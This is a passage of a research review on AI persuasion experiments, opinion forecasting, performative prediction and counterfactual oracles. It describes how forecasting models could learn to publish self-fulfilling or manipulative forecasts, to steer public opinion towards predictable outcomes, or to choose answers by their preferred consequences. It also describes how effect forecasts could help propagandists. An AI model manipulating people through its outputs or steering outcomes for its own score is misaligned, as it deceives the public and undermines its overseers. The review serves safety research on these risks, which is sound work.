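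People can write persuasive messages without being able to tell which will persuade most. This supports the view that persuasion and prediction are separate skills, but it also makes a good predictor more valuable. If consultants could already rank messages well, a campaign would gain little from a model that did the same. GPT-4 forecast the results of survey experiments much better than chance, so a campaign could get forecasts from a model that its own staff can't make.

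### AI systems against expert persuaders

Until recently, language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between the two, though results varied widely between studies. In *This House Debates AI*, the largest Llama 3.1 model won 51.2% of its debates against experienced human debaters.

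Newer models have overtaken expert human persuaders. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The first three measured changes in agreement with British policy positions in the same way as the reward-model experiments, but participants had a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade by providing information.

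| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Points of agreement added |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 more per conversation | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
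| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI systems | none | about 13 |

The debaters had even chosen the issues, by voting on which positions they could argue most persuasively. The best individual persuader in the first two experiments, a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI average.

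The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. The tool thus offered the feedback someone would need to become a better predictor. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. Their deficit against the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

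Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages closed the gap. It normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a version of the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no significant difference between people and AI.

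Hackenburg and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage to the volume of information. That explanation does not require the AI to model its listener better than a debater does. The evidence for the number of claims is weaker than the evidence for speed and length, because only speed and length were randomly assigned. Slow, short replies may also make a conversation duller, and participants did enjoy those conversations less and feel less understood.

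The researchers list several reasons why making more claims could persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a long list may just look like a strong case, or a persuader who makes 37 claims may be more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener. If the last reason is the main one, making many claims is a substitute for predicting which one will work, and a persuader who could predict that would need to make only that claim. The AI in these conversations could make many claims, so it didn't need to know which would work. A 30-second advertisement or a single headline has room for only a few, so prediction might matter more there, but the experiments don't test this.

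In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the human persuaders raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a little over three times as much. (An earlier version of the paper reported nearly three times as much.) About four and a half months later, neither the humans nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

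### Flooding the listener with facts

A persuader who models the listener should gain from tailoring messages to that person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports a 2024 test of this by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, with GPT-4 and 3,681 Americans. The topics were immigration and whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. Some participants read a generic argument against their position, and others read one tailored to their earlier survey answers. A third group argued with GPT-4 over six turns, and a fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers had predicted that each approach would persuade more than the one before.

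All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for tailoring or conversation, in experiments large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. Personal information also added little in the reward-model experiments. Argyle and colleagues cite other studies in which tailoring did help, so its effect may depend on whether the persuader has only a few survey answers about someone or data on which messages have already worked on similar people.

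Theory of mind is the ability to understand other people's behaviour through what they believe and want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game designed so that telling the listener every fact fails. The persuader knows how each of three policy proposals would affect three outcomes. The listener knows only five of these nine facts. Learning the right two of the missing facts makes the persuader's proposal the most attractive to the listener, but learning all four makes a rival proposal more attractive. The persuader therefore has to find out what the listener knows and values, and then choose what to reveal.

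In the first experiment, the listener was a program that always chose the proposal that best suited its assigned values, given what it had learned. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 6% of games, no better than random disclosure, while human persuaders won 29%. The humans asked more questions and revealed about half as many facts. The researchers then replaced the program with human listeners. When the listeners played an assigned role, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%. When the listeners acted on their own values, o3 won 43% and human persuaders won 37%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but o3's large deficit had disappeared, even though it still asked few questions and revealed many facts. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3's messages in the role-playing games would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

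This is the clearest evidence that a model can have one of these skills without the other, because o3 was poor at working out what a listener thought but good at changing it. The evidence is limited because human listeners volunteered information that the program withheld, which made o3's weakness matter less. o3 also dates from April 2025, so current models may plan better.

### Forecasting an individual's change of mind

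Two 2026 studies test more directly whether language models can predict when someone will be persuaded. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) uses discussions from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a badge to anyone who persuades them. The researchers cut off discussions partway through and asked two Llama models for the probability that the original poster would award a badge.

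They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the badge was awarded, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against the reference forecast | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, raw | 0.312 | −0.350 | 0.555 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, rescaled | 0.238 | −0.030 | 0.776 |
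| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 0.282 | −0.222 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rescaled | 0.236 | −0.022 | 0.765 |

The raw forecasts were worse than always predicting 50%. Rescaling them with a small amount of data helped, but their skill was still negative, meaning they did worse than giving every discussion the same probability, the overall rate of badges. F1, which combines how many badges a model catches with how often its forecasts of a badge are right, makes the forecasts look better than they are. The Brier and skill figures together imply that authors awarded badges in about 64% or 36% of the test discussions. If the rate was 64%, always predicting a badge would give an F1 of 0.78, slightly above the best score in the table.

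Forecasts improved when Freeborn and colleagues added labels for the rhetorical strategies in each reply. Concessions and empathy were associated with more badges, while attacks on the author's assumptions, and even logical reasoning and evidence, were associated with fewer. This seems to contradict what Hackenburg and colleagues found, but nobody assigned the strategies at random, so people may have conceded points mainly to authors who were already wavering.

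In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after every message from GPT-5. GPT-5 was persuasive, but about half the participants barely changed their belief, and the others shifted a good deal early on and then drifted partly back. Ordinary language models simulating the listeners did not reproduce these patterns well. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, scored their conversations at about 64 out of 100 for resemblance to human behaviour, compared with 80 for real participants.

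The researchers also built a listener around a Bayesian network of related beliefs. A language model splits each message into separate arguments, the network updates the listener's beliefs, and the model writes the reply. This listener scored 81 on another model's rating of how human the conversation looks, which doesn't measure how accurately it forecasts changes of mind. Still, the result suggests that a language model can persuade people even if asking it to play the listener doesn't produce an accurate simulation of them.

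### What a sceptic concludes

A sceptic could conclude from these results that opinion forecasting adds little danger. Skilled campaigners can't predict which messages work, and o3 could persuade people without working out what was in their minds. The AI systems that beat world champions did so largely by writing more, and lost their advantage when they had to write less. If persuasion depends mostly on volume, anyone who wants a persuasive AI can already have one. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, is similarly doubtful about personalisation, and argues that facts and evidence persuade people, as we should hope they would.

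This is largely right for conversations. The assistant that serves a value target is a greater concern than the forecaster behind it, since it talks to people all day and can produce 37 claims in a few minutes without a forecaster. Its developers will not limit its influence on users' values by restricting the forecaster. They might do so by making its answers on contested questions shorter and slower, though this would make it somewhat less useful to people who want the information.

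The argument is weaker if it is taken as a general claim that prediction is useless to persuaders. Choosing replies by their predicted effect made the open Llama models more persuasive. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3's success rate against the program rose from 6% to 65% when it could see what the listener knew and valued. With people acting on their own values, it rose from 43% to 94%, although that comparison rests on 41 games and loses statistical significance if the researchers exclude fewer games. So o3 could use information about a listener's mind when given it, but was bad at getting that information itself.

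### Choosing the topic, the audience and the moment

All these studies also hold fixed most of what a campaign has to decide. The researchers or the debaters picked the issues, a survey company supplied the listeners, and the conversation took place when the participant logged on. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of AI persuasion, compared a system that generates many replies and picks the best to a team of speechwriters whose client gives the speech most likely to sway the audience. The comparison assumes the client already has an audience and a subject. A model that forecasts a whole population's opinions could be most useful before those are chosen, in deciding which subject to raise, with whom, and when.

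There is some evidence that these choices matter. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 1.4 points more in the 2018 races than in the 2020 presidential race. Within the presidential race, even a perfect predictor choosing among 20 advertisements would have gained only about 0.6 points. But the 2018 races differed from the presidential race in many ways, and the gap between the two kinds of race in 2020 was only 0.3 points. Hewitt and colleagues also found somewhat larger effects among independents than among partisans. Advertisements did less to make people like a candidate as election day approached, though their effects on vote choice showed no such decline.

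In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points depending on the issue. It was 8.7 points among participants with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement. Because these figures compare the AI with humans, they are only weak evidence of where an AI campaign would have the most effect. The evidence on timing is stronger. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so conversations held a year too early would lose most of their effect.

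The contrast between laboratory results and ordinary life is also consistent with this reply, but doesn't establish it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion succeeding outside studies, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that AI systems probably do not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Campaigns may have been raising the wrong subjects with the wrong people, but a simpler explanation is that few people have such conversations unless somebody pays them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, and forecasting people's opinions doesn't give a campaign access to them.

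The rest of the reply is conjecture. None of these experiments let a persuader use a population forecast to choose a topic, an audience or a date. Campaigns already make those choices with polls, so a forecaster matters only to the extent that it improves on them, and the studies don't measure that improvement.

A rough example shows how accurate a forecast would have to be to help a campaign choose its targets. Suppose a campaign can add 2 percentage points of support to one of 20 ballot measures, three of which are heading for between 48% and 50%. If it picks at random, it changes the result 15% of the time. With a perfect forecast, it changes the result every time, using the same messages. But GPT-4o's forecasts of American opinion three years ahead were off by 4.8 points on average, far too much to identify those three measures reliably. A national forecast with errors of that size may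 still be good enough to inform a debate about value targets. A forecaster that could identify, week by week and district by district, which measures were within 2 points of passing would be much more useful for persuasion, even if it had never been used to score messages.

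## Published forecasts that change the opinion they describe

A forecast can change opinion without anyone writing a persuasive message. If people read that most of the country will soon support a policy, some may start supporting it to be with the majority, and others may campaign harder against it. A forecasting system whose figures appear in the news can therefore influence public opinion, even if its operators never let anyone use it to score messages.

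### When a public forecast can still be correct

Some social scientists thought this effect made accurate forecasting impossible. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people would act on a published economic forecast and so prove it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani responded by proving that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be right, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

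Let p be the published figure for future support, as a share between 0 and 1, and let f(p) be the support that results once people have read it. The forecast is correct if

f(p) = p.

Such a p, known as a fixed point, always exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome can't be lower than the forecast at p = 0 or higher than it at p = 1, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1.

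If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a published forecast of 40% leads to 50% support, and a forecast of 80% leads to 70%. Only a forecast of 60% comes true. As long as people keep reacting the same way, forecasters can find this figure without knowing the formula by publishing each result as the next forecast. Starting from 40%, they would get 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on, halving the distance to 60% each time.

If f jumps, there may be no correct figure. In Perdomo's example, an event is 1 percentage point more likely than forecast if the published chance is 50% or less, and 1 point less likely if it is higher, so every figure is wrong by a point. But a forecaster that picks at random between 50% and a figure just above it will be right on average. Perdomo also proved that an algorithm can learn such forecasts efficiently from past outcomes, even if people's reactions jump.

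### Choosing between two accurate forecasts

When people react to a published forecast, more than one forecast can turn out to be correct. Suppose many people want to be on the winning side, so support ends at 20% if the published figure is below 50%, and at 80% otherwise. A forecaster that publishes 20% will be exactly right, and so will one that publishes 80%. The two forecasts are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them, but the choice changes final support by 60 percentage points.

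This can happen without a sudden jump. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, while its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the smooth curve the paper uses to relate the published forecast to the actual chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The 60% forecast is unstable, because if the newspaper publishes a slightly lower number, the actual chance is lower than that number, and repeated updates carry the forecast down to 10%.

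However, more than one forecast can be correct only if people react strongly to the published figure. For both 20% and 80% to be correct, raising the published figure by 60 points must raise the outcome by 60 points. If the outcome always changes by less than the published figure does, as when publishing p produces the outcome f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, only one forecast is correct. The same is true if f is continuous and a higher published figure always lowers the outcome.

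Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that a forecaster's influence on people is less worrying than its ability to choose among several answers that would each come true once published. People consult a forecaster because they want its answer to affect what they do. But a capable system could learn to pick the answer whose consequences it prefers, and all its forecasts would still be correct.

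### What a score for accuracy rewards

Machine-learning researchers call this problem performative prediction, a term that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. *Performative Prediction* distinguishes stable predictions from optimal ones. A forecast is stable if, given the outcomes it brought about, no other forecast would have had a smaller error, so the forecaster has no reason to revise it after seeing them. A forecast is optimal if it has the smallest error when each alternative is scored on the outcomes that alternative would have brought about. In the example with two answers, 20% and 80% are both stable and both optimal.

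The two ideas come apart when the forecast is the chance of a yes-or-no event. Let p now be the published chance that a referendum passes, and let the actual chance again be 0.3 + 0.5p. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected loss is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

| Published chance | Actual chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
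| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Publishing the honest forecast of 60% leaves the chance at 60%, but the forecaster does best by publishing 100%. That forecast raises the chance to 80%, so it is still 20 points too high. The forecaster gains despite this error because the referendum's result becomes easier to predict.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every rule under which honest forecasts normally score best, some reactions to the forecast make a dishonest one score higher. With two possible outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small, but it then penalizes small errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. No rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

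Random variation in surveys can reward a forecaster for shifting a population's support. An honest forecast of 60% has no error if support then lands exactly on 60%, but real survey results fluctuate, and they may fluctuate less at another level of support. Suppose that publishing either 20% or 80% would move support close to that figure, and that support would then vary by about 4 points from one survey to the next near 20%, but by only 2 near 80%. The average squared error would be 16 for the low forecast and 4 for the high one, so a forecaster trained to minimise error would publish 80%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) warns of this pull towards predictable worlds, which need not be good ones. A country is easy to forecast, for example, if everybody in it repeats the same opinions.

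Much of the literature on performative prediction treats steering outcomes as desirable. Perdomo argues that a good predictor should use its influence, which is sensible in medicine, where doctors predict heart disease partly to prevent it. But it is bad advice for a forecast that developers use to learn which values an AI should serve, because a forecaster that steered opinion towards easily predicted values would determine the values it was supposed to find.

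Whether a language model takes its own influence into account when forecasting depends on its training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model trained on historical text has never influenced the events it learned to predict. Its training therefore rewards neither accounting for its own influence nor ignoring it, and nobody can be sure which the model will do when asked about the future. They give the example of a model that predicts a fall in a share price. Its readers sell, and the price falls. The prediction can come true even if nobody wants the price to fall, because anyone who expects the fall is better off selling.

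Developers can also create the incentive by accident. If they repeatedly keep whichever version of a model has the best record on published forecasts, they favour versions whose forecasts were self-fulfilling. Even with ordinary retraining, the outcome can depend on an arbitrary first forecast. In the two-answer example, a first forecast of 45% leads to 20% support, and a model retrained on that result will keep publishing 20%. If the first forecast had been 55%, the model would have ended up publishing 80%.

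### How strongly people react

Researchers have studied reactions to polls and forecasts mostly in elections. A bandwagon effect occurs when people move towards the side that is ahead, and an underdog effect when they move towards the side that is behind. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* applies the bandwagon effect to polls about policies as well as candidates. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, reports that researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are. It attributes bandwagon effects to quick, unreflective judgment and underdog effects to concern for fairness.

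Forecasts can also change who votes. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran experiments on forecasts that give each candidate's chance of winning. These forecasts made people more certain of the result, reduced turnout and confused many people. For example, a candidate forecast to get 52% of the vote, with a typical error of 2 points, has about an 84% chance of winning. A reader who mistakes that 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide. Messing recalled in an article for Good Authority that forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning the 2016 election, which she lost.

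If a forecast keeps more of the favourite's supporters at home than of the opponent's, it makes the outcome it predicts less likely. There would then not be several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from, though the forecast could still change the result. The experiments suggest that an operator can influence people through a forecast's format as well as its figure, since 52% of the vote and an 84% chance of winning can describe the same race. They do not show that forecasts decided the 2016 election.

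The closest evidence for forecasts of values comes from research on changing norms. *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (Sparkman and Walton, 2017) reports three online and two field experiments on what happens when people learn that others are changing their behaviour. In one, people in line at a Stanford café read either that some people "limit how much meat they eat" or that some "are starting to limit" it. Of those who read about the change, 34% ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of the others. Stanford News (2017) stressed that the researchers had not asked anyone to eat less meat or given them reasons to. Participants expected the trend to continue, and this expectation helped explain why they followed it.

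Readers of a published value forecast learn which way opinion is expected to move and how far. GPT-4o, for example, projected that acceptance of same-sex relations will reach 80% by 2100. If people conform to the norm they expect, publishing that projection could help bring it about.

Later results were much weaker. Sparkman, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Scalable Dynamic Norm Menu-Based Intervention to Reduce Meat Consumption*, put similar messages on restaurant and online menus. In the first three of their four field experiments, vegetarian orders rose by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the increase was not always statistically significant. People may be more likely to miss a line on a menu than a statement a researcher asks them to read. If so, the effect of a forecast in a newspaper column may be closer to the menu result than to the café result.

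Telling people about a norm can also push some of them the other way. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a critical review, describes a 2024 German experiment by Dannenberg, Klatt and Weingärtner. They told university students that most of their peers were vegetarian and that these peers would observe their next meal. This had no overall effect, but men ate more meat than they otherwise would have. The message described a current majority, not a trend, so the finding does not directly contradict the café result. The review also notes that meat consumption has been rising almost everywhere for decades. A true statement that some people are eating less meat can therefore give readers a false idea of where society is heading.

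The meat experiments did not vary a forecast figure, so they can't show how steep f is. That steepness determines how much publishing a correct forecast changes opinion. Suppose support would reach 60% if nobody published a forecast, while most people expect it to stay at 50%. If support rises by 1 point for every 10 points by which the published figure exceeds that expectation, the only correct public forecast is about 61%, and publishing it adds only about 1 point of support. If support rises by 5 points for every 10, the correct forecast is 70%, and publishing it adds 10 points. The menu results make the weaker reaction seem more plausible, at least for a single exposure, but they measured lunch choices, which are very different from moral judgments.

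### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

The best-known remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In a small, randomly chosen share of cases, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. In all other cases people read the answer and the oracle receives nothing. Its reward is

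I × S,

where S is the accuracy score and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. Only hidden answers count, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts disappears: events in the world where people read the answer no longer affect the reward.

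A published forecast can change the outcome even when the forecaster has no incentive to influence it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network would have had to publish a forecast of 10.5 to be correct. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

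In the two-answer example, if support would end at 45% without a forecast, an honest counterfactual oracle answers 45%, and publishing that figure lowers support to 20%. If the unpublished outcome would be 55%, publishing it raises support to 80%. The oracle does not have the goal of steering anyone, but its operators still change the country's opinion when they publish its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, to limit an oracle to a short list of safe answers, doesn't help either, since a single percentage is enough to change opinion. They say that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

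People sometimes want a forecast that fails after publication. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of an oracle that identifies future risks, whose users hope to prove it wrong. A developer looking for a value target may likewise prefer to know what people would think if no forecaster had influenced them.

Counterfactual scoring of opinion forecasts is also slow. Operators could hide forecasts for a tenth of all survey questions and score those when the next survey came in, but a forecast for 2050 would have to stay hidden until 2050. No one could put the same question to another oracle in the meantime, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke warn, the first oracle might predict the second one's answer and its effect. If several companies publish similar forecasts, hiding one would change little.

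### Asking about a world without the forecast

A simpler version skips the special scoring and asks a model what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is safe with very capable models. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so a model told that nobody saw its forecast might infer that something strange had happened, such as a hostile AI taking over, and predict from there. Operators would do better to commit in advance to letting a random number decide whether they read the answer, and then ask about the case where they don't. Even then, other AI systems might predict the hidden answer and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore lean towards asking about worlds with no powerful AI. For a value target, this would leave out one of the most likely influences on what people will think.

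Heitzig has a simpler objection. A forecast made on the assumption that nobody will read it may no longer be accurate once people have read it. This is decisive for a school board that needs to know how many parents will support a new curriculum. It is less damaging for a value target, because a developer would want to leave out the forecaster's own influence, among other things.

When a published forecast changes opinion, nobody can check whether it would have been accurate had it stayed private. Operators could estimate the forecast's effect by publishing it in some randomly chosen districts, withholding it in others, and comparing later opinion. The estimate would probably be too low, because news travels between districts. It would also help anyone who wanted to move opinion by publishing forecasts.

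### Delaying publication

If operators seal a forecast until the survey is over, readers can't react to it in time to change the result, and the operators get a fair test of accuracy. Tests on past surveys have the same advantage, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking models only about the past for this reason. But a sealed forecast can't inform public debate about the period it covers. Sealing it also doesn't prevent all influence, since a developer might train an AI towards the forecast and help to make it true. And a good record on sealed forecasts is likely to make people trust and follow the next one that operators publish.

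### Newer training methods

Some recent proposals try to remove the incentive to steer without waiting for hidden forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a decision-maker who asks for predictions about each available action. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has a reason to push them towards the action with the most predictable result. Hudson proposes scoring several forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what the others lose. A more predictable world makes the task easier for all of them, so it gives none an advantage. In toy experiments, this made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour that forecasters had already learned. The method would suit an operator deciding which forecast to publish, but millions of separate readers are harder to treat as one decision-maker.

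Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want training to depend only on a fixed set of data, so that nothing rewards a model for the consequences of its published answers. Developers may not choose between versions by how well their forecasts came true after release, and later outcomes can enter only as ordinary data for a future model. This removes the most obvious way of rewarding self-fulfilling forecasts, but the new data would still contain the effects of earlier forecasts. If a forecast had pushed support in a country down to 20%, a later model trained on that data could reasonably predict 20% again.

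When several forecasts would each come true if published, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate software that follows written rules, which people can audit. Heitzig mentions one rule from their work, which is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm. To apply that rule to opinion forecasts, somebody must make a political decision about whether 20% or 80% support for a policy would do more harm, though auditors could see that decision.

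### Publishing a range

Heitzig proposes to avoid the choice by publishing a range calculated by a fixed rule. The range must be self-consistent, meaning that the outcome should fall inside the range whichever part of it readers settle on. Many ranges can meet this condition, including the useless answer of 0% to 100%, so the rule selects the smallest.

In simple cases, the published range runs from the outcome without a forecast to the figure that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If support would be 40% without a forecast, and publishing a forecast p would make it f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, repeated forecasts would go 40%, 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on towards 60%, so the range is 40% to 60%. The proof requires that the outcome rises smoothly with the published figure, or at least never falls, and that a range never provokes a stronger reaction than some single figure inside it would.

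The range can still depend heavily on its starting point, which is the outcome if no forecast is published. In a smooth version of the two-answer example, a starting point of 45% gives a range of about 20% to 45%, and a starting point of 55% gives about 55% to 80%. A small error in estimating the starting point would therefore replace one range with the other. Heitzig's second rule includes every self-consistent figure, which here gives a range of at least 20% to 80%. That range doesn't favor either side, but it gives a developer almost no guidance on which values to aim at.

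Readers may not interpret a range the way the theory assumes, either. Westwood and colleagues found that many people misunderstand forecasts given as probabilities. A newspaper could also print only the middle of the range, which would reduce it to a single figure. To calculate the range, the forecaster has to estimate how people would react to figures that nobody has published. These estimates are effect forecasts in which the published figure is the message. If an operator let customers see them, a propagandist could use them to choose which number to announce.

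## Training AI towards predicted future values

Developers can act on a forecast of human values without publishing it, by training an AI system to hold the predicted values. ProgressGym, a collection of data, models and tests that Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, is meant to make this possible and so stop AI systems from locking in today's moral errors. An AI would learn how human values changed in the past and use that to predict how they will change next.

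### Nine centuries of text and eighteen models

The data consist of 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English. Legal documents make up more than two thirds of the text by length, and the rest comes from libraries of old books and other historical documents. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, Qiu and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text. They then taught the models to answer questions, using about 3,000 exchanges chosen to contain no moral views or references to any period.

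Each of the resulting 18 models represents the people of its time. When the researchers asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model's answer was that the king is accountable to God, and the 21st-century model's was that it depends on the culture.

Qiu and colleagues measure a model's values with 5,104 questions covering 19 dimensions. Ten dimensions concern moral rules, such as not killing and not deceiving. Five concern fairness, loyalty, purity and similar considerations, and four concern worldviews, from traditional to postmodern. A model's answers give 19 numbers, and they compare two models by the cosine similarity of these numbers, which is 1 when both sets are in the same proportions.

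These models are weak evidence about historical values. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, and Qiu and colleagues concede that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The mix of sources also changes over time. The legal documents, for example, start only in 1710, so some of the apparent change in values may come from differences in which kinds of documents survive.

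### Following, predicting and co-evolving

Each of the three tasks moves through the centuries in order. At every step the AI learns which answers to a moral questionnaire that century's model prefers. In PG-Follow, the score is the similarity between the AI's values and those of the current century. PG-Predict compares the AI's values with those of every century and gives later centuries more weight:

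U = Σₙ Σₘ max_{k ≥ m} sim(AIₙ, centuryₖ).

Here AIₙ is the AI at step n. For each century m, the formula takes the AI's best match among the centuries from m onwards. A close match with the 21st century therefore counts for every m, while a close match with the 13th counts only once. PG-Coevolve uses the same formula but replaces the AI's values with those of simulated humans who have been learning from the AI.

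Qiu and colleagues tested three simple methods. The first trains the AI on the current century's preferences and makes no forecast. The second draws a straight line through the last two centuries' preferences and extends it by one century. The third fits a curve to the last three centuries' preferences and extends it by two. Suppose the 17th-century model preferred answer A, scored +1, and the 18th-century model preferred answer B, scored −1. The straight line gives −3 for the 19th century, so the AI's training data include the preference for B three times.

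The researchers combined each method with two standard ways of training on preferences: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use one. The table shows the scores of the versions that retrained the AI from its original state at every step.

| Method | Follow, out of 8 (RLHF / DPO) | Predict, out of 45 (RLHF / DPO) | Co-evolve, out of 45 (RLHF / DPO) |
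|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 4.3 / 6.9 | 16.8 / 31.3 | 38.6 / 36.7 |
| Straight line | 6.2 / 6.8 | 27.2 / 31.0 | failed / 36.5 |
| Curve | 6.8 / 6.6 | 29.5 / 29.8 | failed / 39.0 |

Forecasting did not clearly help. With DPO, the method that made no forecast did best even on the prediction task. The highest prediction score in the study, 31.7, also came from a version that made no forecast and kept building on the previous century's AI. With RLHF, forecasting raised the prediction score a lot, but in the co-evolution task it left the AI unable to follow instructions. The curve with DPO got the best co-evolution score but the worst prediction score of the three DPO methods. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and give no error bars, so a difference of 2 points out of 45 may be due to chance.

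None of these methods would help a propagandist, since they extend past preferences without any information about what changed them.

### What the transition function describes

In the formal model, the transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of people's next values, s′, given their current values, s, and the AI's words, a. The AI never observes people's values directly and has to infer them from their answers. In PG-Follow and PG-Predict, the AI's words have no influence, and the next state is the next century's model. In PG-Coevolve, the simulated human trains first on the answers of the next century's model, which represents moral change, and then on the AI's answers, which represents the AI's influence.

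This is a crude picture of persuasion, because the simulated human learns from every answer the AI gives, whether or not there is a good argument for it. An AI that learned this T would discover that repeating an answer makes people more likely to give it, but little else.

The wider research programme aims to learn T accurately, and Qiu and colleagues suggest doing this with statistics or simulated societies of language models. Historical statistics cannot show how T depends on a, because almost nobody talked to an AI during the nine centuries they cover. A simulated society could show this to the extent that its members react as people do, and it would then also be a model of persuasion.

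### Why the co-evolution score can reward steering

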